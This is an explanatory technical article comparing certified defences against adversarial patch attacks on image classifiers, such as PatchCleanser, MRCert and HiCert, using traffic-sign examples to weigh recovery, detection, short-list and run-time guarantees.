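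The results for house numbers are more encouraging for a sign reader. A transformer's certified accuracy rose from 67.5% to 76.8%, while its clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. With a ResNet, the 26-step search reached 67.5%, the 71-step search 69.5% and the exhaustive search 69.3%, so the shorter searches lost little accuracy. A rival method, which masks the regions that seem to influence the network most, reached only 55.8%. Greedy Cutout is the natural method to try next on the traffic signs.

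### Choosing a better network

Two networks with similar clean accuracy can respond very differently to masks. On Flowers-102, a dataset of flower images, Xiang and colleagues' transformer had 99.6% clean accuracy and 96.3% certified accuracy without Cutout. Their ResNet had 93.9% clean accuracy but only 61.0% certified accuracy. Cutout raised certified accuracy to 98.0% for the transformer and 84.8% for the ResNet. The researchers attribute the difference between the networks to transformers' greater robustness to masking. The transformer is slower, taking 16.7 milliseconds per image compared with 12.9 for the ResNet.

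Pretraining the network on a large image collection can also help, though the evidence is thinner. *PatchCURE* retests PatchCleanser with a transformer trained only on ImageNet's standard training images. Clean accuracy was 82.5% and certified accuracy 61.1%, compared with 83.9% and 62.1% in the original paper, which used a larger image collection. The extra data seems to have added about 1 point of certified accuracy and left the gap almost unchanged.

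In the traffic-sign study, after masked training, the pretrained ResNet-50 certified 6.5 percentage points more of the signs than the small network did. The ResNet-50 also has 32 times as many parameters and takes larger images, so we can't attribute the whole difference to pretraining. With ordinary training, the ResNet-50 certified only 4.8% of the signs, so a strong network still needs masked training.

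### PatchCURE's adjustable design

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole network for every mask. PatchCURE runs the first part of the network only once, applies the masks to its output, a grid of numbers called features, and then runs only the rest of the network for each mask. Splitting the network at a later layer leaves less work to repeat.

Masking the grid is safe only if the patch can't affect all of it before the masks are applied. A vision transformer divides a 224 × 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of squares and normally lets every square influence every other. PatchCURE lets squares influence each other only within fixed groups in the first part of the network. The masks must then cover every group that the patch touches.

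The shape of the groups therefore strongly affects how much of the image a mask must hide. If each group is a vertical strip 32 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch can touch two strips, and a mask has to hide at least 29% of the image. If each group is a block 32 pixels wide and 32 high, the patch can touch four blocks, which cover only 8%. The table gives PatchCURE's results on ImageNet against a 2% patch. The transformer has 12 layers, and with a split after layer 0, all of them run again for every mask.

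| Groups | Split after layer | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended transformer | – | 83.7 | – | 191.7 |
| Strips, 32 pixels wide | 12 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |
| Strips, 32 pixels wide | 6 | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 |
| Strips, 32 pixels wide | 0 | 82.2 | 47.8 | 19.7 |
| Strips, 16 pixels wide | 12 | 76.3 | 47.1 | 182.0 |
| Blocks, 32 × 32 pixels | 12 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 158.1 |
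| Blocks, 32 × 32 pixels | 0 | 82.5 | 61.6 | 2.0 |

The fastest setting runs almost as fast as the undefended model and certifies 44.2% of the images, compared with 26.0% for PatchGuard, an earlier defence of similar speed, but it loses 5.4 points of clean accuracy. With the 32-pixel strips, moving the split from layer 12 to layer 0 makes the defence about ten times slower and adds only 3.6 points of certified accuracy. Switching from those strips to blocks at layer 0 adds another 13.8 points but makes the defence ten times slower again.

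A user with a fixed time limit can choose the most accurate setting that meets it, but fast settings may do badly on digits. With 32-pixel strips and a split after layer 6, PatchCURE had 95.7% clean accuracy on house numbers but only 33.8% certified accuracy, a gap of 61.9 points. PatchCleanser had 71.7% certified accuracy on house numbers against a slightly larger patch.

### What CertMask's proof assumes

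The largest reported improvement comes from CertMask. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser. CertMask's masks are 48 pixels wide, compared with 64 for PatchCleanser, and it applies only one at a time, so it never hides more than 4.6% of the image. Two of PatchCleanser's masks can hide 16%.

CertMask's condition concerns where the masks go. A mask M pixels wide hides a patch p pixels wide only if the patch's centre lies in the mask's central zone, which is M − p pixels wide. If these zones cover every point of the image k times, at least k masks hide any permitted patch. The main experiments use k = 6.

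When the labels disagree, CertMask looks for a label with exactly six votes. If the six masks that hide the patch give the right label, this search finds it only if the attacker fools the classifier under every other mask, even one that leaves just a corner of the patch visible. If the attack fails under one of those masks, the right label gets a seventh vote and the attacker can win, as in the earlier example. The conference version of the paper by Lyu and colleagues has the same rule and no theorem about the vote.

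Another experiment also suggests that CertMask's certification check doesn't test the vote. Against a 3% patch, the researchers used six identical copies of every mask. Clean accuracy was 82.0% and certified accuracy was 78.6%, the same as with one copy of each. We would expect this if the check only tests whether the classifier is right under each individual mask. Passing such a check would be enough for certified detection, since an attacker could never make all the labels agree on a wrong answer. Xiang and colleagues measured 74.3% for a detection defence with the same patch size and type of classifier, close to CertMask's 75.5%.

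CertMask's speed advantage over PatchCleanser is also doubtful. One round is faster than two with the same set of masks, but CertMask uses a much larger set. For a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks, the formula in the paper gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, each requiring a classification. PatchCleanser usually needs little more than 36 classifications and never more than 666. Until someone proves that the vote returns the right label, a buyer who needs recovery should not count the 13.4 points as a gain.

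### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy is near zero, but clean accuracy is high | The classifier never saw masked images in training | Train with Cutout, then try Greedy Cutout |
| Errors are concentrated under a few mask positions | Those masks hide the detail that separates the classes | Use these masks more often in training, and make the masks smaller |
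| Most single masks pass, but many pairs fail | Two masks together hide too much | Use more and smaller masks, or a network that copes better with masking |
| People can't read the sign with two patch-sized squares blanked out | A permitted patch can change the digits | Accept a weaker guarantee or use a fallback for these signs |
| Accuracy under attack is close to certified accuracy | Most of the gap is real failures | Improve the training or the network, since a sharper proof would add little |
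| Accuracy under attack is far above certified accuracy | The attack is weak or the proof is too strict | Attack the defended model directly, then try smaller masks |
| Certified accuracy is good, but the defence is too slow | The whole network runs again for every mask | Use fewer masks or PatchCURE with a later split, and measure certified accuracy again |
| One round of masking certifies far more than PatchCleanser | The check may prove detection only | Ask for a proof that the final label is right |

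## When to settle for detection or a short list of labels

If a patch can turn a 30 speed-limit sign and an 80 sign into the same ambiguous image, no defence can recover both labels. But a defence can raise an alert on that image and leave the decision to a fallback. Certified detection guarantees that an attack either leaves the label right or triggers an alert. Systems that return several answers can instead guarantee that the right label stays on a short list. Both guarantees are easier to prove than recovery, so they can cover more images, but not every system can use an alert or a list.

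### One mask at a time

A masking detector can use PatchCleanser's 36 masks but needs only one round of masking. It classifies the unmasked image, then classifies it again under each mask. If any masked version gets a different label from the unmasked image, the detector raises an alert. Otherwise it returns the label.

An image x with true label y gets a detection certificate if the classifier F is right under every single mask:

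F(x ⊙ m) = y for every m in M.

This is enough because, for any permitted attacked version x′, some mask h hides the whole patch. Then x′ ⊙ h is identical to x ⊙ h, so the classifier labels it y. If the classifier gives the unmasked x′ any other label, the labels differ and the detector raises an alert.

The condition for detection takes 36 checks. Two-mask correctness, the condition for recovery, takes 666, including those 36. So with the same classifier and masks, every image that passes the recovery test also passes the detection test.

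An image can pass the test for detection but fail the one for recovery. The classifier labels the earlier photograph with two small 80 signs as "120" only if both signs are hidden. A pair of masks can hide both, so the photograph fails the test for recovery, but no single mask can, so it passes all 36 checks for detection.

Suppose an attacker covers one of the two signs with a plain sticker. The classifier still correctly outputs 80 from the other sign. But when a mask hides the other sign too, the output changes to 120, and the detector raises an alert even though the original label was right. The guarantee allows this, so an alert doesn't prove that the label is wrong.

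Detection cannot protect every image either. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a photograph of a combination lock. When a mask covered the dial, the classifier labelled the photograph "padlock" with 95% confidence. A patch large enough to replace the dial with plain metal would produce an ordinary picture of a padlock. A detector could catch this attack only by also raising alerts on real padlocks.

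Such cases should be rarer than those where recovery fails, because a single patch has to make an 80 look convincingly like a 30, not just ambiguous.

### From missing certificates to false alerts

The detector also raises alerts on images that nobody has attacked. Under the one-mask rule, a correctly classified clean image triggers a false alert exactly when it has no certificate, because both happen when the predicted label changes under at least one mask. The gap between clean and certified accuracy is therefore the share of clean images that are classified correctly but trigger a false alert.

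Zhou and colleagues measured this on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch. The classifier was right on 82.5% of the unattacked images, and 69.3% were both correct and certified. The detector raised false alerts on the difference, 13.2% of the images, which is 16.0% of those the classifier got right. It also raised alerts on 10.9% of the images that the classifier had got wrong, measured as a share of all images. In total, about 24% of unattacked images caused an alert, and the classifier was wrong on a little under half of those.

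*ViP*, by Li, Zhang and Xie, certified more images with the same kind of network, a vision transformer first trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. It had 83.7% clean accuracy and 74.6% certified accuracy, so about 11% of its correct answers would come with an alert. PatchCensor, an earlier defence with the same rule, certified 69.4%. ViP's masks match the transformer's grid of squares and are 48 pixels wide, compared with 64 in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. This may explain much of ViP's lead over the 69.3% certified in that experiment.

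Li and colleagues also used their transformer, ViP, for recovery by voting on narrow strips. Clean accuracy was then 70.4% and certified accuracy 40.3%, which is 34 points lower than with detection. Much of that difference comes from the strips, since PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified recovery with masks, about 12 points below ViP's detection.

The advantage is greater for large patches. Against a patch 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image, ViP certified 53.4% and PatchCleanser 20.5%. At that size, ViP hides a third of the image at a time, while PatchCleanser's two masks can hide almost two thirds. The two defences used different classifiers, but that probably can't explain a 33-point difference.

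Results are worse on traffic signs. Zhou and colleagues certified 74.3% of the German signs with the one-mask rule, with 97.5% clean accuracy. Nearly one in four correctly read signs would therefore cause a false alert. Training on masked signs might reduce these false alerts, since it greatly improved certified recovery.

A buyer comparing detectors needs to know how each study counted these alerts. In the clean accuracies above, an image is correct if its label is right, with or without an alert. Other studies count an alert on a clean image as an error. By that measure, ViP's clean accuracy would be about 74.6%, the same as its certified accuracy, and there would appear to be no gap between the two.

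### Minority Reports and the alert threshold

The one-mask rule raises an alert even if a different label scores only slightly higher under a single mask. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) added a confidence threshold to control these alerts.

The defence's masks are two pixels wider than the patch and move one pixel at a time, so wherever the patch is, all nine masks in some 3-by-3 block of neighbouring positions cover it completely. For each block and each label, the defence drops the lowest of the classifier's nine confidence scores and averages the rest. The block votes for a label if that label's average reaches the threshold, and abstains if no label's does. The defence raises an alert when blocks vote for two or more different labels.

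A clean image is certified if every block votes for the right label. At least one block will still vote for that label wherever the attacker puts the patch, so any vote for another label triggers an alert.

Suppose the classifier is only 70% confident in the label 80 when masks cover the digits of an 80 sign. If the threshold is 90%, that block abstains. An attacker could put a sticker over the digits and perhaps make all the other blocks vote for 120. No block would disagree, so the sign has no certificate. If the threshold is 60%, the block votes for 80 and the attack would trigger an alert.

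But on another 80 sign, the classifier may be 70% confident of 30 when masks cover the digits. The block abstains at the higher threshold, where the defence returns 80 without an alert, but at the lower threshold the block votes for 30 and causes a false alert. Lowering the threshold gives more certificates and more false alerts.

McCoyd and colleagues measured the tradeoff on CIFAR-10 with 5-pixel patches, counting an alert on a clean image as an error. Their classifier scored 92.5% without the defence. At one setting, the defence kept 92.4% clean accuracy but certified only 43.8%. Another setting certified 77.6% and narrowed the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 48.6 points to 1.2. However, clean accuracy fell by nearly 14 points to 78.8%, presumably mostly because of false alerts.

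Xiang and colleagues compared Minority Reports with PatchCleanser on ImageNet, using the same masks and a 2% patch. The highest certified accuracy was 74.3% for Minority Reports and 62.1% for PatchCleanser. But when both defences had a clean accuracy of about 84%, both certified about 60%. The undefended classifier scored 84.8%, so a detection defence with a clean accuracy near 84% can raise false alerts on only about 1% of images.

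Detection's advantage in this comparison therefore depended on accepting more false alerts. A user who can accept very few would do better with PatchCleanser, which certified about as many images and also returns the right label under attack.

### More certificates for more alerts

Zhou and colleagues' method, HiCert, raises more alerts so that it can certify images whose masked versions get different labels. It raises an alert when a masked version gets a different label from the unmasked image, as before, and also when a masked version gets the same label but with confidence below a threshold.

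An image gets a certificate if the classifier's confidence is below that threshold on every masked version it labels wrongly. Suppose a mask over the digits of an 80 sign makes the classifier answer 60 with 55% confidence. The sign fails the one-mask condition because an attacker could put a sticker under that mask and try to make the classifier answer 60 for every masked version. If this worked, all the labels would agree and a one-mask detector would raise no alert.

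HiCert would still raise an alert. With the mask over the sticker, the image is the same as before the attack, so the classifier is still only 55% confident, which triggers an alert if the threshold is 80%. If the attacker aims for 120 instead, the classifier's label under this mask, 60, doesn't match it, which also triggers an alert. If the mask that hides the sticker gives the right label, the earlier proof applies.

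The table compares rules on ImageNet, using the same classifier and a 2% patch for each. PatchGuard++ is an earlier detector that ignores disagreements below a confidence threshold. False alerts are the percentage of correctly classified clean images that cause an alert. False silence is the percentage of misclassified clean images that cause no alert.

| Rule | All images certified (%) | Correct, certified and no alert (%) | False alerts (%) | False silence (%) |
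|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.8 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0.7 | 98.3 |
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 5.6 | 80.3 |
| One-mask rule | 69.3 | 69.3 | 16.0 | 37.9 |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 81.6 | 61.4 | 25.6 | 21.3 |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 93.8 | 42.4 | 48.6 | 6.1 |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 97.5 | 13.7 | 83.4 | 1.3 |

With a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies 93.8% of the images, including about two thirds of those the classifier gets wrong. But it also raises an alert on almost half of the images the classifier gets right. With a threshold of 1, it would certify every image and raise an alert on all of them, so the guarantee would be worthless. The certified percentage alone is therefore not enough to judge a detector. The share of images that are correct, certified and free of alerts is highest under the plain one-mask rule.

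In return, when HiCert raised no alert on a clean image, the label was right 97.5% of the time with a threshold of 0.8, compared with 91.3% under the one-mask rule. HiCert could suit a system that handles only the clearest cases automatically and sends the rest to people.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the images without certificates were actually vulnerable. They attacked 500 images from each dataset with patches optimised against the undefended classifier. For almost every ImageNet image that failed the one-mask condition, they found an attack that succeeded without raising an alert. They found one for more than a quarter of the traffic-sign images that failed it. A sharper proof for the one-mask detector would therefore certify few additional ImageNet images, though it might certify more traffic signs.

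Detection also works with fewer masks. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the number from 36 to 4, HiCert's time per image fell from 155 to 20 milliseconds. The percentage certified hardly changed, and false alerts rose by about 5%. The same reduction lowered PatchCleanser's certified accuracy by 18 points. A detector also has no second round that an attacker could prolong.

### Who suffers from a forced alert

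An attacker can trigger alerts on purpose. A detection certificate guarantees that any permitted patch that fools the classifier on a certified image will trigger an alert. Certifying more images therefore gives an attacker more images on which fooling the classifier is sure to trigger one.

Detection may be enough at a checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a wanted person who wears a sticker to make a face recognition system mistake them for someone else. If the system raises an alert, an officer takes a closer look, which the attacker wanted to avoid.

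Someone who puts a sticker on a speed limit sign can be gone before the alerts begin, and the alerts do them no harm. Detection is a poor choice for driving unless the car has a good fallback.

Zhou and colleagues suggest reducing unnecessary alerts by taking several photographs of an item in quick succession, since similar images often get different results. But if one photograph without an alert is enough to pass, the attacker gets several chances to avoid an alert.

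### CrossCert's guarantee against alerts

CrossCert combines two recovery defences, PatchCleanser and a voting defence that classifies strips of the image. It returns PatchCleanser's label and raises an alert if the two defences disagree or if PatchCleanser has to fall back on the majority label. Zhou and colleagues changed PatchCleanser's second round so that this fallback never happens on an image with a recovery certificate.

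If both defences have a recovery certificate for the same label, both return that label under every permitted attack. They always agree, so the attacker can't change the answer or trigger an alert. Zhou and colleagues call this an unwavering certificate. It also rules out a false alert on the clean image, because the clean image counts as one of the permitted versions.

If only the voting defence has a certificate, an attacker may be able to make PatchCleanser return a wrong label. The voting defence still returns the right one, so the two labels differ and CrossCert raises an alert. CrossCert can even guarantee detection when neither defence has a certificate, provided that no patch position lets an attacker make both return the same wrong label.

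On ImageNet with a 2% patch, the results divide the images into five groups:

- 39.5% get the right label without an alert under every permitted attack.
- 18.3% always get the right label, but an attacker may be able to force an alert.
- 5.3% may get a wrong label under attack, but only with an alert.
- 18.6% get the right label when nobody attacks, without any guarantee.
- 18.2% get a wrong label even without an attack.

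PatchCleanser alone would return the right label for the first two groups, 57.8% of the images, and it never raises alerts. The second defence therefore adds a guarantee for only 5.3% of the images and may let an attacker force alerts on 18.3%. It may also catch attacks on some of the images without a guarantee, but Zhou and colleagues can't promise that. For most users, this seems too little benefit to justify running two defences.

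The exception is a system that needs alerts but must avoid unnecessary ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an automatic passport gate that matches a traveller to a certified photo. With an unwavering certificate, an injury or an object covering part of the face wouldn't cause an alert if the affected area is no larger than the permitted patch.

### Keeping the right label on a short list

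When a system shows several answers and lets a person choose, it may be enough to guarantee that the right one stays among the k highest-ranked under every permitted attack. This guarantee is called a top-k certificate, and ordinary recovery is the case where k is 1.

CostCert (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) obtains such certificates from a voting defence. Suppose a sign reader classifies 224 strips of an image and a patch can reach 50 of them. Of the other 174, 80 vote for the right label, 50 for one rival and 44 for another. The first rival needs 30 more votes to tie with the right label and the second needs 36, so an attacker who controls 50 votes could put either rival ahead.

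Older methods compare the right label with one rival at a time. Either of the two rivals could overtake it alone, so these methods guarantee only a place in the top three. But the attacker would need 66 votes to lift both rivals above the right label at once and has only 50, so the right label is sure to be in the top two.

In general, let c₁ to c_k be the k rivals with the most votes out of the patch's reach. CostCert issues a certificate if, for every patch position,

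Σ max(0, votes for y − votes for cᵢ) > number of votes in reach,

where the sum runs over the k rivals and counts only votes out of reach. With k = 1, this reduces to BagCert's finer voting condition.

The difference is greatest for large patches. A 96-pixel patch can touch 114 of the 224 strips when each strip is 19 pixels wide. Suppose the other 110 all vote for the right label. The attacker's 114 votes are enough to lift any one of the other 999 ImageNet labels past it. The older methods therefore assume that all 999 might overtake it at once, and guarantee only a place in the top 1,000. But the attacker would need 220 votes to bring two labels level with it, so CostCert can guarantee a place in the top two.

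Zhou and colleagues report that CostCert kept up to 57.3% certified accuracy against a patch of this size, while PatchGuard's fell to zero. That figure must be for a list of at least two labels, because no voting defence of this kind can guarantee that the correct label ranks first when the patch can affect more than half of the votes. With PatchGuard, the median ImageNet image needed a list of one label against a 32-pixel patch, but all 1,000 against an 80-pixel patch. PatchCleanser can't give top-k certificates, because its proof requires every masked version of the image to get the same label.

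A short list suits a shopping app that finds products from a photo. Zhou and colleagues describe attacks on Taobao and JD.com in which a patch pushed the right product down to second place or out of the top two. If the right product is still on the screen, the customer can probably recognise it.

Zhou and colleagues also mention apps that identify medicinal herbs, where the case for a short list is weaker. The guarantee keeps the correct herb on the list but doesn't restrict the other entries, so an attacker may be able to put a toxic herb first. A user who can't tell the two plants apart gains little from having the right one listed second.

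A longer list of answers doesn't help a machine that acts only on the top one, but some machines could use the whole list. For example, if the true speed limit is certain to be among the two best answers, a car that obeys the lower one will never exceed the limit because of an attack. The attacker might still slow the car to 30 on a motorway, which is dangerous.

### Choosing a guarantee

| Guarantee | What it promises for a certified image | What the attacker can still do | Whom it suits |
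|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery (PatchCleanser) | The right label under every permitted attack | Try to change the label of uncertified images, with no alert | Systems that must carry on without help, such as a driverless car |
| Detection with very few false alerts (Minority Reports with a high threshold) | No wrong label without an alert | Force alerts, and target images on which the classifier hesitates | Users who can't afford a second round of masking; others do better with recovery |
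| Detection by the one-mask rule (ViP, PatchCensor) | No wrong label without an alert | Force an alert with any patch that fools the classifier | Checkpoints and other places where staff are at hand and an alert hurts the attacker |
| Detection with many alerts (HiCert) | No wrong label without an alert, for nearly all images | Force alerts, though many clean images cause them anyway | Screening in which a missed error is far worse than a manual check |
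| Unwavering certificate (CrossCert) | The right label and no alert | Force alerts or try to change labels on the other images | Automatic gates that need alerts but must not stop people needlessly |
| Short list (CostCert) | The right label among the k best answers | Fill the other places, including the first | People who can recognise the right answer when they see it |

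## What a certificate on a live input requires

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is an average over test images, so it can't be used to determine whether a car's reading of a particular speed limit sign is protected. The pseudocode in *PatchCURE* and in Saxena and colleagues' paper shows that the certification check needs a clean image and its true label, neither of which is available to a car on the road.

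A system computes a run-time certificate on an unlabelled image that may already contain a patch. It can then act on certified readings and abstain on the rest. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes this as the standard use of a certificate.

### Certifying the image that arrives

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) worked out how to do this for patches in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. Their models label every pixel of an image, but the same argument applies to models that give the whole image a single label.

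Let x be the clean photograph, which the system never sees, and x′ the image that arrives. If x′ differs from x only inside one patch, then x differs from x′ only inside the same patch. Repainting that region would turn x′ back into x, so if x′ is in A(x), then x is in A(x′). Suppose the defender can prove that the defended model D gives the same label to every image in A(x′). That set includes the clean photograph, so

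D(x′) = D(x).

The system has returned the same label it would have without an attack. It doesn't need to locate the patch or detect whether there is one.

This works because an attacker who can add a patch could also remove it within the same limits. Some attacks aren't reversible in this way. Zargarbashi and colleagues give the example of inserting words into a text. Undoing an insertion requires a deletion, so the defender has to certify the received text against deletions.

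Yatsura and colleagues point out that certified detection can't provide a run-time certificate, because its guarantee depends on a check of the clean image. If the clean image failed that check, an attacker may be able to make all the labels agree on a wrong answer without triggering an alert, so the absence of an alert doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct.

Voting defences can already issue run-time certificates, because counting votes requires no true label. But the attacker may have changed some of the votes before the image arrives. In the earlier example with 224 strips, an image needs a lead of more than 100 votes for a certificate, and an attack can reduce the lead by 100. To be sure of a certificate after any attack, the clean image needs a lead of more than 200 of the 224 votes.

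In general, the proof for x′ has to allow for one more patch anywhere in x′. The resulting images can differ from the clean photograph by two patches, the attacker's and a hypothetical one. Yatsura and colleagues therefore proposed testing clean images against two patches. If no two patches can change the label, every version of the image with one patch will get a run-time certificate. The clean image is then round-trip certified, and round-trip certified accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly and pass this test.

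The requirement is hard to meet. On ADE20K, a benchmark of everyday scenes, Yatsura and colleagues found that 42.0% of pixels were correct and round-trip certified against a patch covering 0.1% of the image. With the same model, an ordinary recovery certificate covered 46.2% of pixels against a patch five times as large.

### Why double masking cannot certify an attacked image

PatchCleanser and PatchCURE have higher clean accuracy than voting defences, so run-time certificates from double masking would be more useful. The obvious approach is to replace the unknown true label with the classifier's own label for the image as received, x̂:

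F(x̂ ⊙ m ⊙ m′) = F(x̂) for every m and m′ in M.

This check is sound because, if an image passes, PatchCleanser returns the same label for every permitted change to it, and one of those changes restores the clean photograph. But Zhou and colleagues prove in *MRCert* that if a clean image passes, no patched version of it that fools the classifier can pass.

Suppose a clean 80 sign passes the check, meaning the classifier predicts 80 under every mask, and a sticker then makes the classifier predict 120. One of the masks hides the whole sticker. Under that mask, the attacked sign looks exactly like the clean sign, so the classifier predicts 80. The attacked sign therefore fails the check, which requires a prediction of 120 under every mask.

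PatchCleanser still returns 80 for this sign, as its recovery theorem guarantees, but the car can't distinguish this reading from an unprotected one. If the car acts only on certified readings, it will reject the sign, and any effective sticker will force it to abstain.

Using more masks doesn't solve the problem. A defender could set up double masking for two patches, with two masks to hide them and two more to test the result. Some combination of masks would hide the sticker and bring back the 80, so the attacked sign would still fail.

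Ignoring the unmasked image and requiring only that the masked versions agree with each other doesn't help much either. That check could certify an attacked sign if the sticker fools the classifier on the unmasked image but fails under every mask. If the sticker works under even one mask, the labels include both 80 and 120, and the sign gets no certificate.

### How MRCert handles clean and patched images

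MRCert avoids this problem by applying different conditions to clean and patched images. It doesn't know in advance which kind it has received, so it tries these steps in order:

1. If the label stays the same under every pair of masks as on the unmasked image, MRCert returns that label. It treats the image as clean.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added. If it finds one, it treats the image as having one harmful patch and returns that mask's label.
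3. Otherwise, it looks for two masks whose joint label stays the same when any two more are added, and returns that label.
4. If all of this fails, it returns the label of the unmasked image.

The 80 sign with the sticker fails step 1 because the classifier reads 80 when the mask covers the sticker and 120 when the image is unmasked. At step 2, the mask over the sticker qualifies if the classifier still reads 80 no matter which two masks MRCert adds.

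MRCert adds two masks here, where PatchCleanser would add only one, because a certificate for the received image must also cover versions with a second, hypothetical sticker. Suppose a first mask leaves both stickers visible and the classifier outputs 120. One added mask might hide only one sticker, and the other might keep the output at 120. Two added masks can hide both stickers, which shows that the output depended on them.

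The certificate requires one more mask than the step that produced the label:

- An image that passes step 1 gets a certificate if its label stays the same under every combination of three masks.
- An image that passes step 2 gets a certificate if some first mask keeps its label when any three more masks are added.
- An image that reaches step 3 or 4 gets no certificate.

Suppose a clean sign meets the first condition, so the classifier labels it 80 under every combination of three masks, and someone then adds a sticker. If the sticker changes the label, the mask over it passes step 2, since the classifier still outputs 80 with that mask and any two others. A mask that gives a wrong label cannot pass, because adding the mask over the sticker would restore the label 80. MRCert therefore returns 80. The second condition needs a fourth mask because the hypothetical sticker may be the second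 one on the sign, in which case two masks hide the stickers and two test the result.

For round-trip certification, the classifier has to give a clean image the same label under every combination of four masks. After an attack, one mask removes the patch, and the classifier then gives the same label under any three others, which is enough for a certificate at step 2. Double masking needs the same condition to recover from two patches, so MRCert doesn't need a more robust classifier than double masking does in that case. MRCert contributes a procedure that can certify the attacked image itself.

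With PatchCleanser's 36 masks, the number of distinct checks grows from 666 with up to two masks to 7,806 with up to three and 66,711 with up to four. MRCert saves work by using PatchCURE's split network. Zhou and colleagues report that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. A car at 50 km/h covers 34 metres in that time. This delay hardly matters in a laboratory, but a run-time certificate is useful only if it arrives before the car has to act.

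### What MRCert can certify

The table gives MRCert's results on clean test images, with round-trip figures for the voting defence VOT in the last column. Standard double masking can't be round-trip certified. Patch widths are for images 224 pixels wide.

| Test set | Patch | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Round-trip certified (%) | VOT, round-trip certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16 px | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 | 30.5 |
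| ImageNet | 32 px | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| ImageNette | 16 px | 99.3 | 95.7 | 87.4 | 80.5 |
| ImageNette | 32 px | 98.9 | 89.6 | 66.7 | 57.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 px | 98.1 | 86.2 | 63.3 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 px | 97.6 | 67.4 | 28.2 | 28.6 |

On ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch, MRCert classifies 81.3% of clean images correctly, but only 15.6% are guaranteed to keep a certificate after an attack. Even its ordinary certified accuracy of 39.5% is 13.9 points below PatchCURE's with the same network, because MRCert requires the right label under three masks instead of two.

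The network's design explains much of the drop between the two patch sizes. The first part of the network processes the image in 14 vertical strips, each 16 pixels wide. A 16-pixel patch can touch two strips, so each mask must hide at least two, and four masks can hide eight of the 14. A 32-pixel patch can touch three strips, so four masks can hide 12. To pass, an image must still get the right label from the remaining two strips, or 14% of the picture. A 48-pixel patch can touch four strips, so four masks could hide the whole picture, and this version of MRCert can't offer round-trip certification at that size.

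Zhou and colleagues also tested MRCert on images that already contained a patch. They attacked 500 random ImageNet images with a 16-pixel patch, choosing the worst result from 80 random starts for each image. The patch fooled the undefended classifier on 427 of them. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 150 of those 427, or 35.1%. PatchCURE certified none of the 427, as expected from the proof, and 64 of the 73 images on which the attack had failed.

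However, PatchCURE classified more of the 500 patched images correctly, 67.6% against 62.4% for MRCert. With a 32-pixel patch, which fooled the classifier on every image, PatchCURE was right on 62.2% and MRCert on 49.0%, though MRCert certified 24.8% and PatchCURE certified none. A system that must act on every reading would therefore do better with PatchCURE, and MRCert is worthwhile only if the system acts differently when a certificate is missing.

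MRCert's certification rate under attack could fall below 35.1%, because the patches in that test targeted the undefended classifier, and an attacker who wanted to prevent certification would target MRCert. The round-trip certified accuracy of 38.7% holds even against that attacker. It is higher than 35.1% because it is a share of all images, whereas the 35.1% leaves out the images on which the patch failed to fool the classifier, which are probably easier to certify. MRCert certified 44.2% of all 500 patched images.

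### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation needed for run-time certificates by accepting a weaker guarantee. They start from randomized smoothing, which protects against small changes to every pixel. In their tests, it classified 2,000 noisy copies of each image. Their method, ProxC, approves a prediction if the classifier's confidence in it is high enough on a single noisy copy.

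ProxC's confidence threshold is chosen by running the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled clean images. It is set to the lowest value at which ProxC rarely approves an image that the full certificate rejects, with an allowance for what an attacker could change. This limits false approvals, meaning inputs that ProxC approves even though an attack has changed their label. The limit was 5% in the main experiments.

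On ImageNet with a radius of 0.14, ProxC approved 48.5% of images with the right label, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing. It needed 51 classifications per image, 50 of them to choose the label, instead of 2,000. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%.

The 5% limit is an average over all inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the rate can be higher for some classes. The limit also assumes that the attacker doesn't control which clean images the system receives. An attacker with a sticker can choose which sign to put it on, and would choose one from a vulnerable class. ProxC is better suited to tasks with many images where a few errors are tolerable, such as the dataset audits Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest.

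### A stable answer can still be wrong

Cullen and colleagues object that users will take such a certificate as a sign that an input is safe. A certificate shows that a label is stable, but a wrong label can be stable too. An attack may move an image so far into the region of the wrong label that small changes can't move it back, and the attacked image then gets a certificate. Users therefore can't tell from a certificate whether an input has been attacked. Cullen and colleagues argue that only the absence of a certificate gives reliable information.

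For example, someone could cover an entire 80 sign with a printed 120 sign. The classifier would predict 120 under any masks that leave enough of the sign visible, and MRCert could certify that prediction. The proof would be valid because no permitted patch could change the prediction, but the car would drive at the wrong speed.

MRCert assumes that every input is either a benign image, meaning one that nobody has attacked, or a benign image with one patch of the permitted size. The printed sign is larger than that, so the assumption fails and the certificate guarantees nothing about the original. When the assumption holds, the certificate covers the benign image, so an attacked image can still be certified, but only for the label that MRCert would have returned without the attack.

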